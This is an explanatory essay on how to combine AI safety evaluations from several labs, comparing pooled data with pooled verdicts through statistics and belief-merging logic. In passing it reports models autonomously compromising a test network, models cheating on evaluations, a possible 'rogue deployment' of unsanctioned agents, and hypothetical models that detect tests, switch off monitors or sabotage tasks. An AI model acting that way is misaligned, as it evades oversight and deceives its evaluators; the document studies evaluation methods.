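# Combining AI Safety Evaluations from Several Labs: Merging the Data or Merging the Verdicts

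## What do labs have to combine, from test logs to final verdicts?

AI developers, government institutes, non-profits and security firms all test AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. Here, "lab" means any of these organisations. An evaluation is a set of tasks that a lab runs on a model, with a rule for scoring what the model does. The lab uses the results to reach a verdict, for instance that the model stays below the level of risk at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. Often several labs have evidence on the same question, while a regulator, a customer or the developers themselves want one answer.

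To reach a single answer, labs can merge their data, which means pooling their results and judging them once as a whole, or merge their verdicts, which means each lab judges its own results and contributes only the judgement. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions even if no lab has made a mistake, because each step between a test run and a verdict discards some information and involves a choice that another lab might have made differently.

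### From a test run to a failure rate

A recent evaluation called Zero Energy involved nearly all of these steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, built a simulated network of a fictional research company without deliberately planting a way in. It then ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the network. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026), AISI gave the models a goal but no hints, kept them offline and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. The network had automated defences but no human team watching it.

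These settings affect the result before anyone scores anything. AISI turned the safeguards off because it wanted to know what the models could do. A tester asking what a criminal could get out of the public product would leave them on. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even the software that feeds questions to a model can change its score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an older model, LLaMA 65B, had two published scores on the same general-knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers had used different software.

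Each test run produces a log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any record created by using an AI system, including the instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, the commands it issued, what the computer returned, and data such as timestamps and error codes. For an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, one log can cover thousands of steps. The log is the fullest evidence a lab has, but it has gaps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because its instructions come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider. Testers also need to store the model version, the provider and all the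 settings with the log, or it may be impossible to interpret later, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the public AI institutes of nine countries and the EU.

Grading turns the log into an item-level result, the score of one model on one task in one run. This was easy in Zero Energy, where a model succeeded if it submitted the correct password hash (a scrambled form of the password that also works as a credential) for an administrator account, and otherwise failed. Harmful behaviour rarely has such a clear test. For example, a grader may have to decide whether an agent deceived the user or just phrased something badly. Testers often leave such decisions to another language model with a written scoring guide, and the international guide advises them to compare a sample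 of its grades with human ones. The harm rate then depends partly on the grader. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline answers, produces a higher rate for the same model. Grading can also contain bugs. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring error in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Finally, a pass-or-fail grade doesn't record how a model failed, so a coding agent that makes a syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the code.

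The lab then averages the results of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. AISI left out GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run because an infrastructure fault had cut it short. That seems reasonable, but counting the run as a failure would have lowered the model's success rate from 100% to 92%.

A larger test makes it easier to see what an average loses. Dubois and colleagues describe one with 40 hacking exercises, each run ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. Suppose a safety test had the same structure and the model did something harmful in 1% of attempts, or four runs. Four tasks could have gone wrong once each, or a single task could have gone wrong in four of its ten runs. The second case would mean the model has a specific, repeatable flaw, but the rate is 1% either way. Item-level results would show which case occurred, yet evaluators routinely discard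 them once they have the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

### Margins of error, probabilities and thresholds

A rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, so a careful lab reports it with a 95% confidence interval. This range comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repetitions if the lab repeated the whole test many times. Loosely, it covers the true rates that are plausible given the observed count. For twelve successes in twelve runs, the interval (by the exact method explained below) runs from 74% to 100%. A count of zero also leaves uncertainty. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on filters that protect AI agents, gives an upper end of 1.2% for a filter that let through none of 320 harmful prompts, and warns that a printed 0.0 is no guarantee.

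The interval accounts for random variation but not for problems such as a lenient grader or a misconfigured network. Its width also depends on whether the lab wants to generalize to new runs of the same exercises or to new exercises. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on all similar questions, and the interval for the second is wider. Ten runs of one hacking exercise don't sample ten different exercises, so a lab that treated the 400 attempts above as 400 independent draws would usually get too narrow an interval for a claim about hacking in general.

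A lab can then calculate a probability, using arithmetic that Kaur sets out. The lab names two hypotheses, say a worrying harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one of 0.5%, and states the odds it gave them before the test. It multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the ratio is about 0.07, so a lab that began at even odds ends with a 7% probability of the worrying rate. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result has a ratio of 0.77 and lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. The lab chooses both the starting odds and the pair of hypotheses. Someone who receives only the final 7% can't tell how much of it came from the test and how much from what the lab believed beforehand.

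A verdict comes from comparing the rate, the interval or the probability with a threshold. In Zero Energy, the threshold was OpenAI's own "Critical" level for cybersecurity. CursDeGuvernare reported that both models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, and that AISI found this supports OpenAI's assessment that they reach that level. So the verdict rested on more than the success rate. A reader who sees only "Critical" doesn't learn about the 12 out of 12 result, the absence of human defenders or the accidental head start, or how far past the threshold the models are.

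A lab can raise a false alarm by reporting a breach when the model is within the limit, or it can miss a real breach. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real breach, and it depends heavily on the number of runs. Kaur calculates that if the true harm rate is 1%, a lab needs 299 prompts before the chance of seeing no harmful responses drops below 5%. Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a breach reduces false alarms, but it also reduces power if the number of runs stays the same.

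### One model or a whole industry

Sometimes several testers examine the same model. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gave Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating on its test CheatBench, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found the same model cheated in 4.1% of cases on its own set of 25 scenarios. Because the model is the same, the gap must come from the tests, the way each tester ran the model, or chance. The most obvious explanation is that the tests differ, and both figures may be accurate for their own tasks.

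In public results, different organisations rarely report scores for the same model on the same test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards* that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

In the other situation, each developer examines its own model and someone wants a conclusion about all of them. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the evaluator METR set a goal of assessing the risk of losing control of AI at each company, then combining the assessments into a public one for the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about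 how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

When labs test different models, their results can differ without any test being wrong. If one company's model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs and another's in 2%, the average of 1.05% is neither model's rate. Someone also has to decide whether a claim that "the industry" is over the limit means that the typical model is, that at least one is, or that all are. For a harm that a single model could cause, "at least one" seems like the right reading, and an average across companies could then hide a model that is over the limit.

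### What a lab can hand over

Merging data and merging verdicts are the two ends of a range of options. A lab can share what it has at any step from test log to final verdict, and the later the step, the less the recipient can do with it.

| What the lab hands over | What the receiving party can still do |
|---|---|
| Full logs | Grade every run again by one common rule; look for broken or compromised runs |
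| Item-level results | Compare labs task by task; compute a different average |
| Counts, or a rate with its interval | Pool the rates; apply a different threshold |
| A likelihood ratio or a probability | Weigh the strength of each lab's evidence |
| A verdict with its reasons | See whether labs that agree do so on the same grounds |
| A bare verdict | Count votes |

Labs can also combine summary scores, which are less detailed than test logs but more informative than final verdicts. A developer that would never release transcripts of its model planning a cyberattack may not mind releasing a count such as "5 of 400", and for some questions that count is enough. Batzner and colleagues designed a shared format for test results that separates the two kinds of information, with one record for the overall score and an optional companion file for the prompts, answers and scores of single items.

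Counts are worth pooling only if whoever combines them knows that they measure the same thing, and the information needed to check this is often missing. Across the 31 formats that Batzner and colleagues collected, an average of only 23% of entries stated the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. If three labs start from the same prior odds and each reports a final probability, whoever combines the results must first remove those odds from each one, or they will be counted three times. Labs can avoid this problem by reporting likelihood ratios instead.

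### Three labs with 400 runs each

A small invented example can be used to compare merging the data with merging the verdicts. Three labs test the same model with the same tasks, settings and grader, and each does 400 independent runs. Lab A sees 4 harmful actions, and Labs B and C see 5 each, so the observed rates are 1%, 1.25% and 1.25%. The labs have agreed that the limit is 0.5% and that a lab reports a breach only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above that limit.

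Every observed rate is at least double the limit, but the rule requires each lab to consider whether chance could explain its count even if the model were within the limit. At a true rate of exactly 0.5%, a lab should expect 2 harmful actions in 400 runs, but it will sometimes see 4 or 5. The lower end of the interval is the true rate at which a count at least as high as the lab's would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. At any lower true rate, that chance would be smaller. A lab that follows the rule therefore raises a false alarm at most 2.5% of the time.

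This places the burden of proof on the claim of danger. A lab that reports no breach has failed to rule out a rate within the limit, but it hasn't shown that the model is within it. To show that, the lab would need the upper end of its interval to fall below 0.5%. That is impossible with 400 runs, because the upper end is 0.92% even if none of them produces a harmful action. The lab would need 736 runs without a harmful action.

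The labs also have to agree on the formula for the interval. All three use the calculation just described, the "exact" method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The *Membrane* paper uses another standard formula, the Wilson interval, and at counts of four or five the choice between the two can change what a lab reports.

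## Can merging data and merging verdicts give opposite answers?

They can, even when every lab applies the agreed rule correctly. The three labs with 400 runs each are already a case of it.

If the model's true harm rate were exactly 0.5%, a lab would see 4 or more harmful actions in 400 runs about 14% of the time, and 5 or more about 5% of the time. Under the rule, a breach requires a result that would occur by chance at most 2.5% of the time, so none of the three labs can report one. Together, the labs saw 14 harmful actions in 1,200 runs. A model at the limit would average 6 and would reach 14 or more only about 0.4% of the time, so the combined result is a breach under the same rule.

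| Evidence | Harmful actions | Observed rate | Lower end of 95% interval | Verdict (limit 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4 of 400 | 1.00% | 0.27% | No breach |
| Lab B | 5 of 400 | 1.25% | 0.41% | No breach |
| Lab C | 5 of 400 | 1.25% | 0.41% | No breach |
| All runs pooled | 14 of 1,200 | 1.17% | 0.64% | Breach |

The pooled rate is the average of the labs' own rates, but it is based on three times as many runs as any one of them. A single lab needs 6 harmful actions in 400 runs, a rate of 1.5%, before it can report a breach. With 1,200 runs, 12 harmful actions are enough, a rate of 1%, because chance affects the rate less when there are more runs.

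A better way of counting the votes wouldn't help, because a lab reports "no breach" for any count from 0 to 5. If all three labs had seen no harmful actions, their verdicts would have been the same, yet the interval for 0 in 1,200 has an upper end of 0.31%, which would show that the model is within the limit. The same three verdicts therefore fit both pooled data that establish a breach and pooled data that rule one out. Letting labs answer "not shown either way" wouldn't help either, since with 400 runs that is the right answer for both a count of 0 and a count of 5.

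This example is somewhat sensitive to the choice of formula. Under the Wilson formula, the lower end for 5 in 400 is 0.54%, so Labs B and C would both report a breach and the vote would change to two to one in favor of a breach. But the two methods can still conflict under the Wilson formula. With 4 harmful actions at each lab, the lower end is 0.39% for each lab and 0.57% for the pooled data, so only the pooled data would show a breach. The pooled answer also depends on the labs having used the same tasks, settings and grader.

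The labs could have avoided the problem by combining their P values, without sharing any logs or counts. A P value, such as the 14% and 5% above, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model were exactly at the limit. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the P values, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a standard reference curve, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per study. For the three labs this gives a combined P value of about 1.5%, which is below 2.5% and so a breach. *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis* (Song and Tseng, 2014) gives a similar example from genetics, where five studies with a P value of 0.1 each, none significant by the usual 0.05 standard, combine to 0.01. Fisher's method gives a weaker result for the three labs than the pooled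 counts do (1.5% against 0.4%), but it still leads to the correct verdict. The error arises when each lab turns its P value into a yes or a no.

### When more labs make a majority worse

Adding more labs can make the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed this in 1980 for vote counting, a common way to review a scientific literature. The reviewer counts how many studies found a statistically significant effect and how many did not, then adopts the result of the larger group. Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, sums up their finding as "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions".

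Suppose the model really is over the limit and each lab has a 30% chance of detecting this, which is its statistical power. As more labs test the model, the share that report a breach settles near 30%, while a majority verdict needs more than 50%. A few labs may reach a majority by chance, but this becomes less likely as more labs are added.

For three labs, the chance that at least two detect the breach is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. That is already worse than a single lab on its own. In the running example, a lab has 30% power when the true harm rate is about 1.13%, so these are the odds of catching a model at more than twice the limit:

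| Labs with 400 runs each | Chance that a majority reports a breach | Chance that the pooled data show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 86% |
| 9 | 10% | 98% |

Adding labs makes a majority vote more likely to detect the breach only if each lab has more than a 50% chance of detecting it. If each lab had 60% power, a majority of three would detect the breach 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. Song and Tseng state more generally that if the power of a single study is below the required share of votes, the chance of detection falls towards zero as studies accumulate.

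Statistical power of 30% is realistic, and in medicine it is close to typical. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions*, a survey of 47,384 studies of treatments for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, found a median power of 32% to detect a moderate effect. AI labs can often raise their power by running a test a few thousand more times if each run takes little compute. That is harder when each run requires an agent to work through a whole simulated network, as in Zero Energy, where AISI had about a dozen runs per model.

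McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that the Cochrane network uses for reviews of health research. They object that it counts a study too small to rule out an important effect the same way as a study that found none. In their example, two studies estimate exactly the same effect, but only one is large enough for its result to be significant, so a vote counter would record one success and one failure.

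They do accept some substitutes when a reviewer can't get proper estimates, such as combining P values, or ignoring significance and counting only the direction of each result. All three labs observed a rate above the 0.5% limit, but this is weak evidence under the usual test for such counts. The test treats each lab as a coin toss, and three tosses all come up heads one time in eight. It would take six labs, all above the limit, to bring that probability below 2.5%.

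A safety regulator might prefer to act as soon as any lab reports a breach, rather than require a majority. If each lab has 30% power, at least one of three would raise the alarm 66% of the time, and at least one of nine 96% of the time, which is nearly as good as pooling. But false alarms also become more common. For a model exactly at the limit, one lab with 400 runs reports a breach 1.6% of the time, while at least one of nine such labs does so about 14% of the time. This rule wouldn't have helped in the original example either, because no lab reported a breach.

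Majority voting almost never raises a false alarm. Song and Tseng simulated ten studies of 10,000 genes and looked for the roughly 500 genes that were active in at least six of the studies. Vote counting found 234 genes on average, with practically no mistakes. Their own method, which uses the P values themselves, found 620, but about 18% of these were active in fewer than six studies. Someone who cared only about avoiding false alarms might choose the vote. But when missing a dangerous model would do serious harm, voting seems like a poor choice, particularly as pooling can hold false alarms to a chosen level while losing less statistical power.

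Vote counting can also err in the other direction when studies differ in size. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online textbook, describes two hypothetical small studies with large effects, covering 50 people between them, and a follow-up of 550 people that finds almost nothing. The small studies win by two votes to one. Similarly, suppose two AI labs each see 6 harmful actions in 400 runs and a third sees 20 in 4,000. By the agreed rule, the two smaller labs report a breach and the large one doesn't, so the majority verdict is a breach. The pooled result is 32 in 4,800, with a lower end of 0.46%, which is not a breach. An assessor should hesitate before trusting the pooled figure, because the smaller labs found three times the rate of the large one, and luck may not fully explain that difference, which the vote count wouldn't show.

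### Merging first or asking first

Everything so far has depended on chance, but merging the data and merging the verdicts can give different answers even when the findings are certain. Labs also hold findings that are statements rather than rates, and what follows logically from the merged statements can differ from the merged verdicts.

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, open with a case of three parties and three statements, *a*, *b* and *c*. To make it concrete, let *a* be "the model can tell when it is being tested", *b* "the model can switch off its monitor" and *c* "the model is above the risk limit". Each lab has an evidence base, the set of statements it takes as established:

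- Lab 1 holds *a*, and also that *b* implies *c*.
- Lab 2 holds *a* and *b*.
- Lab 3 holds that *a* is false.

None of the three labs can say whether the model is above the risk limit. Lab 1 knows that a model able to switch off its monitor would be over the limit, but not whether this model can do so. Lab 2 knows that this model can, but not whether that puts it over the limit. Lab 3 knows neither. All three verdicts are "don't know", so an assessor who sees only the verdicts has no answer either.

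Merging the evidence bases gives an answer on *c*. The labs contradict each other about *a*, so an assessor can't add the three bases together, but nobody disputes *b* or the claim that *b* implies *c*. Together, those two statements imply *c*. A majority vote can then settle *a* by two to one, and its result doesn't affect *c*. The merged base therefore contains *c*, the conclusion the assessor needed, which no lab could have reached alone.

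This can happen even when the labs don't disagree about anything. In another example from the same chapter, two parties know that *p* or *q* is true, and a third knows that *p* is true or *q* is false. Say that *p* is "the model deleted the file" and *q* is "the test software had a fault". All three answer "don't know" when asked about *p*, but their statements together prove *p*. If there was no fault, the first two parties' statements imply that the model deleted the file, and if there was a fault, the third party's statement does.

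In these cases the verdicts are only less informative than the merged evidence. In *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015) examine whether the two can contradict each other by comparing two procedures. In the first, an assessor merges the labs' evidence bases and uses the merged base to answer a list of questions, called the agenda. In the second, each lab answers the agenda from its own base, and the assessor combines the answers.

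The comparison needs a fixed policy for getting an answer from a base. They answer "yes" if the base implies the statement, "no" if it implies the statement's negation, and "undetermined" otherwise. They prove that this is the only policy that meets five modest conditions. For example, if the answer to a statement is "yes", the answer to its negation must be "no", and adding information compatible with the base must not overturn a "yes". So the conflict that follows doesn't come from an odd choice of policy.

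Their main example has five labs and two statements. Keep *a* as "the model can tell when it is being tested" and let *b* now be "the model sabotages its task". There are four possible states of the world, and each lab is sure of one:

- Lab 1: it can tell, and it sabotages.
- Lab 2: it can tell, and it doesn't sabotage.
- Lab 3: it can't tell, and it doesn't sabotage.
- Labs 4 and 5: it can't tell, and it sabotages.

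The only question on the agenda is whether the model sabotages its task without being able to tell that it is being tested. Labs 4 and 5 answer "yes" and the others answer "no", so the majority verdict is "no".

To merge the bases instead, the assessor can use a distance-based rule, which selects the state that lies closest to the labs' bases overall. The simplest way to measure distance is to count the statements on which a state and a lab differ:

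| Possible state | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 | Lab 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell, sabotages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Can tell, doesn't sabotage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Can't tell, doesn't sabotage | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Can't tell, sabotages | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last state has the lowest total, so the merged base answers "yes" to the question that the majority answered "no".

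Everaere and colleagues prove that changing the rule doesn't remove the conflict. For merging data, they allow any measure of distance under which differing on more statements never counts as being closer, and any way of combining distances in which moving further from one lab always makes a state worse. Most of the usual rules meet these conditions. For merging verdicts, they assume only that the group adopts the majority answers whenever those answers are complete and consistent. Under every such pair of methods, merging the five labs' data and merging their verdicts give opposite answers.

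When the data are merged, Labs 1 to 4 cancel out because each holds a different state. Whichever state the assessor considers, one of these labs agrees with it fully, one differs on *a*, one differs on *b* and one differs on both. Lab 5 therefore decides the result. In the vote, Labs 1, 2 and 3 outvote Labs 4 and 5, although they agree only that the answer to this question is "no". Two labs support the state they voted down, while only one supports each of the states they favour.

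The choice of questions matters even more without Lab 5, as a further example in the 2017 chapter shows. The four remaining labs each hold a different state. If they vote on every state except "can tell, sabotages", they reject each one by three to one. By elimination, this commits the group to "can tell, sabotages", which three of the four labs also reject. Adding a question about that state shouldn't matter, since each lab's answer to it follows from its other answers. Yet with the question added, the majority rejects all four states, even though one of them must be true. Merging the bases by the distance rule gives "undetermined" for every state, with or without the extra question, which is surely the sensible answer when four labs flatly disagree.

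Merging the data can also be the less sensible route. The 2015 paper includes a case in which every lab answers "yes" but the merged base gives "no". Suppose a model has a chat version and an agent version, and the question is whether the two have the same status, both over the limit or both under it. One lab is sure that both are under, and two labs are sure that both are over, so all three answer "yes". Suppose the assessor then squares the distances before adding them, which penalises states that are far from any one lab. The lowest total is 3, shared by the two states in which one version is over the limit and the other under, against 4 for "both over" and 8 for "both under". The merged base therefore implies that the versions differ, which no lab believes.

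As a finding about a model, the halfway point looks like an artefact because nobody has any evidence for it, though splitting the difference may be reasonable when people are negotiating a budget. Simply adding the distances would have selected "both over", in agreement with the labs. This case therefore counts against one kind of merging rule, whereas the example with five labs counts against nearly all of them. Both examples prove that merging the data and merging the verdicts can conflict under reasonable rules, but they don't show how often this would happen with real evidence.

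### When the agenda covers every possible state

Everaere and colleagues also found that the clash disappears when the agenda includes a question about every possible state of the world. Each way of merging bases then has exactly one matching way of combining answers, and the two always give the same result.

This works because a lab's answers to such an agenda reveal its whole evidence base. The lab answers "no" to each state that its evidence excludes and "undetermined" to the states that remain, or "yes" if only one is left. The answers therefore show which states the lab still considers possible, which is all the information in its evidence base. Combining the answers is then the same as merging the bases, because both start from the same information. Many of the standards that logicians set for merging rules also turn into familiar standards for voting. For example, the requirement that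 logically equivalent sets of bases give the same result becomes the requirement that it doesn't matter which lab cast which vote.

The answers still have to be combined with the right method. For the five labs, a simple majority vote on the full agenda rejects every state, because even the most popular one has only two votes out of five. Choosing the consistent set of answers with the most overall support gives "can't tell, sabotages", as the distance rule did.

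In practice a full agenda is rarely possible. Two statements give four states, ten give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. A lab that answered every question on such a list would in effect have handed over its evidence. On shorter agendas, some standards that are compatible on the full one conflict. Suppose three labs all accept one statement, and two of the three accept another. If the group must accept a statement if and only if every lab does, it can't accept the second, but if it must follow the majority, it has to. Everaere and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both demands on every agenda.

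### Two bits and a permanent 50%

The labs might do better by exchanging opinions repeatedly instead of voting once. Each lab would tell the others how likely it thinks a danger is, revise its estimate based on what it hears, and repeat this until no estimate changes. No lab would have to share its data.

A well-known result supports this. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) considers two parties who start from the same prior probabilities, receive different private information and update by the rules of probability. If each could have observed only finitely many things, going back and forth in this way always brings them to the same probability. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that they agree in fewer than *n*₁ + *n*₂ steps, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of distinguishable observations that the first and second party could have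 made.

But the labs can agree on an answer that their combined information would refute. In the simplest case, there are two independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One lab sees the first bit, the other sees the second, and both estimate the probability that the bits differ. Whichever value a lab sees, the other bit is equally likely to match it or not, so the lab reports 50%. Because it would report 50% in either case, its report gives the other lab no information, and neither has a reason to revise its estimate. They would stay at 50% however many times they exchanged estimates, but would know the answer immediately if they shared the bits.

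Some safety testing questions are like this, such as whether a model behaves differently depending on who is testing it. Each lab knows only how the model behaved in its own tests, which may give no indication of whether it behaved differently elsewhere. Even if two labs each report a 50% chance that it did, comparing their transcripts would resolve the question.

Two parties can still be learning from each other when their stated opinions don't change. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two parties can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In such cases, each repetition rules out some of the things the speaker might have seen, whereas in the two-bit example it rules out nothing.

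Such failures seem to be little cause for worry, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that they are rare. If the prior probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange of opinions takes the parties to the answer they would have reached by sharing their information. The two-bit example fails because 0 and 1 are exactly equally likely. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 with a probability of 60%, and that both labs know this. A lab that sees a 1 now reports a 40% chance that the bits differ, and a lab that sees a 0 reports 60%, so the report reveals the bit. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives a similar example, in which two players estimate the chance that two dice show the same number. With fair dice, their estimates stay at one in six. If the faces have slightly different probabilities, between 16.4% and 17.0%, the number a player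 announces identifies the face that came up.

However, that solution works only if the labs report exact probabilities. If each bit were 1 with a probability of 50.1%, the two possible reports would be 49.9% and 50.1%, and a lab that rounded to whole percentages would report 50% either way, hiding its bit again. The labs also have to work backwards from each other's numbers to the evidence behind them, which requires knowing in detail what the other lab could have seen. An assessor who just averaged the reports could be misled. In the version with 60%, if both bits are 0, both labs report a 60% chance that the bits differ, so the average is also 60%, although the bits are the same.

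Another example in the review is closer to what an assessor would face. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. Once they hear each other's opinion, they should both move up to about 94%, even though they already agreed. If they also shared which flip each had seen, they would move to 99% if the flips were different and stay at 90% if they were the same. An assessor has the same problem when two labs both report a high probability of danger, and needs to know whether the labs have separate evidence or both looked at the same evidence.

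All of this also assumes that the labs started with the same priors. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) points out that parties with different priors may disagree forever. Labs that set their own prior odds, as in the calculation Kaur describes, have no guarantee that talking will lead them to agree.

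## Should evidence always be merged before anyone judges?

Labs can merge the evidence behind their opinions instead of exchanging the opinions themselves. The philosopher Williamson (2009), in *Aggregating Judgements by Merging Evidence*, argued that this is the best way to combine judgements. Under his proposal, a group merges its members' evidence, works out how probable the merged evidence makes a claim, and then decides whether to judge the claim true by weighing what the group stands to gain or lose.

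Williamson (2015), in *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence*, illustrates the last step with a table of utilities, which are scores for how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose the claim is that a model is over the risk limit:

| | The model is over the limit | The model is within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that it is over | 5 | −4 |
| Don't judge that it is over | −1 | 3 |

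If *P* is the probability that the model is over the limit, the expected utility of judging it over the limit is 5*P* − 4(1 − *P*), and the expected utility of not doing so is −*P* + 3(1 − *P*). Judging it over the limit has the higher expected utility when *P* is above 7/13, or about 54%.

The threshold of 7/13 comes from the differences within each column. The right judgement scores 6 points more than the wrong one if the model is over the limit and 7 points more if it is within the limit, so the threshold is 7/(6 + 7). These scores look too mild for a dangerous model. If missing a real breach scored −50 instead of −1, the threshold would fall to 7/62, or about 11%. The group also has to agree on the scores. Williamson would combine the members' own utilities, but a developer and a regulator may disagree widely about how bad a false alarm is.

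### Three reasons to merge the evidence

A verdict depends on the lab that gives it as well as on the evidence. Williamson gives the example of football fans who are all sure, from blind optimism, that their team will win its next match. If the group merges its members' beliefs, it has to be confident too, although nobody has any evidence. If it merges their evidence, it still has none, and is as free to form a view as each fan was. Similarly, two labs could both put the probability of a breach at 30% and give opposite verdicts because one uses the 54% threshold and the other uses the 11% threshold. A vote would make them appear to disagree about the model, when they disagree only about costs.

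Merging the evidence doesn't get rid of such choices, because someone still has to pick the starting odds and the utilities. Williamson accepts that evidence doesn't always determine a single rational probability. But the group can make these choices once and in the open, instead of inheriting a mixture of every lab's. The merged data will still reflect choices each lab made earlier, such as which tasks to run and how strict a grader to use.

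Verdicts and probabilities also don't show how strong the evidence behind them is. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, describe two people who estimate how often a coin lands heads. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice 3 in 10, so both say 30%. If the next ten tosses all came up heads, Ahmed's observed rate would rise to 36% and Beatrice's to 65%. A group that knew only that both had said 30% couldn't tell how far to revise its estimate after those tosses. This seems the best of the three reasons, and the labs with 400 runs each show what can go wrong when it is ignored. But it supports sharing more than a verdict, and counts or likelihood ratios would often be enough.

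The remaining reason is that methods for combining opinions directly run into impossibility theorems. Williamson cites a 1979 result by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser about groups that merge their members' probabilities and utilities separately. No method can always satisfy three conditions:

- The group never picks an option when another has a higher expected utility for every member.
- If all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
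- The group's probabilities don't always follow those of one particular member.

Similar theorems apply to yes-or-no verdicts. Merging evidence avoids the 1979 result by giving up the second condition and sometimes the first. That seems right, because two people who agree after seeing different flips of the biased coin should become more confident once they tell each other what they saw.

### What a group can take for granted

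People need to know what counts as evidence before they can merge it. Williamson argues that evidence is whatever a person rationally takes for granted in the current context, rather than whatever they know. Knowledge has to be true, but scientists treat data as evidence even though they expect some of it to be wrong, which is one reason they pool studies. On this account, a doctor can take for granted that a medicine works, but an auditor checking whether it works can't. Similarly, a grader's scores can be evidence for a lab studying how often a model cheats, but not for a team auditing the grader.

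A group shouldn't take for granted something its members dispute. The standard theory of belief merging says that if the members' evidence bases are compatible, the group should accept everything in all of them. Williamson finds this too strong, because a lab can lack a finding for two different reasons. If the lab never had the chance to make the observation, the group can reasonably accept another lab's word. If the lab considered the finding and declined to accept it for good reason, the question is open, and the group shouldn't automatically add the finding to the merged evidence.

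In the earlier example with three statements, the conclusion that the model exceeds the risk limit relied on Lab 2's finding that the model can switch off its monitor. Suppose Lab 3 reads Lab 2's logs and suspects that the monitor crashed by itself. Lab 3 doesn't claim that the model can't switch off the monitor, so it doesn't contradict Lab 2, and a standard merging rule could still include the finding. Williamson's account excludes the finding from the merged evidence, so the conclusion about the risk limit no longer follows.

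The group can leave a finding out without treating it as false. All three labs can accept that the monitor stopped during Lab 2's test, and the group can then estimate how likely it is that the model was responsible. With a threshold of 11%, even a modest probability might be enough for a verdict of "over the limit".

Williamson gives another example that could easily arise in safety testing. Nearly everyone in a group uses a 99% confidence interval and places a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. One member uses a 95% interval and places it between 0.36 and 0.44. Because the two ranges are compatible, the standard theory would adopt the narrower one, so the least demanding member would set the standard of confidence for everyone. Williamson prefers the wider range because everybody accepts it.

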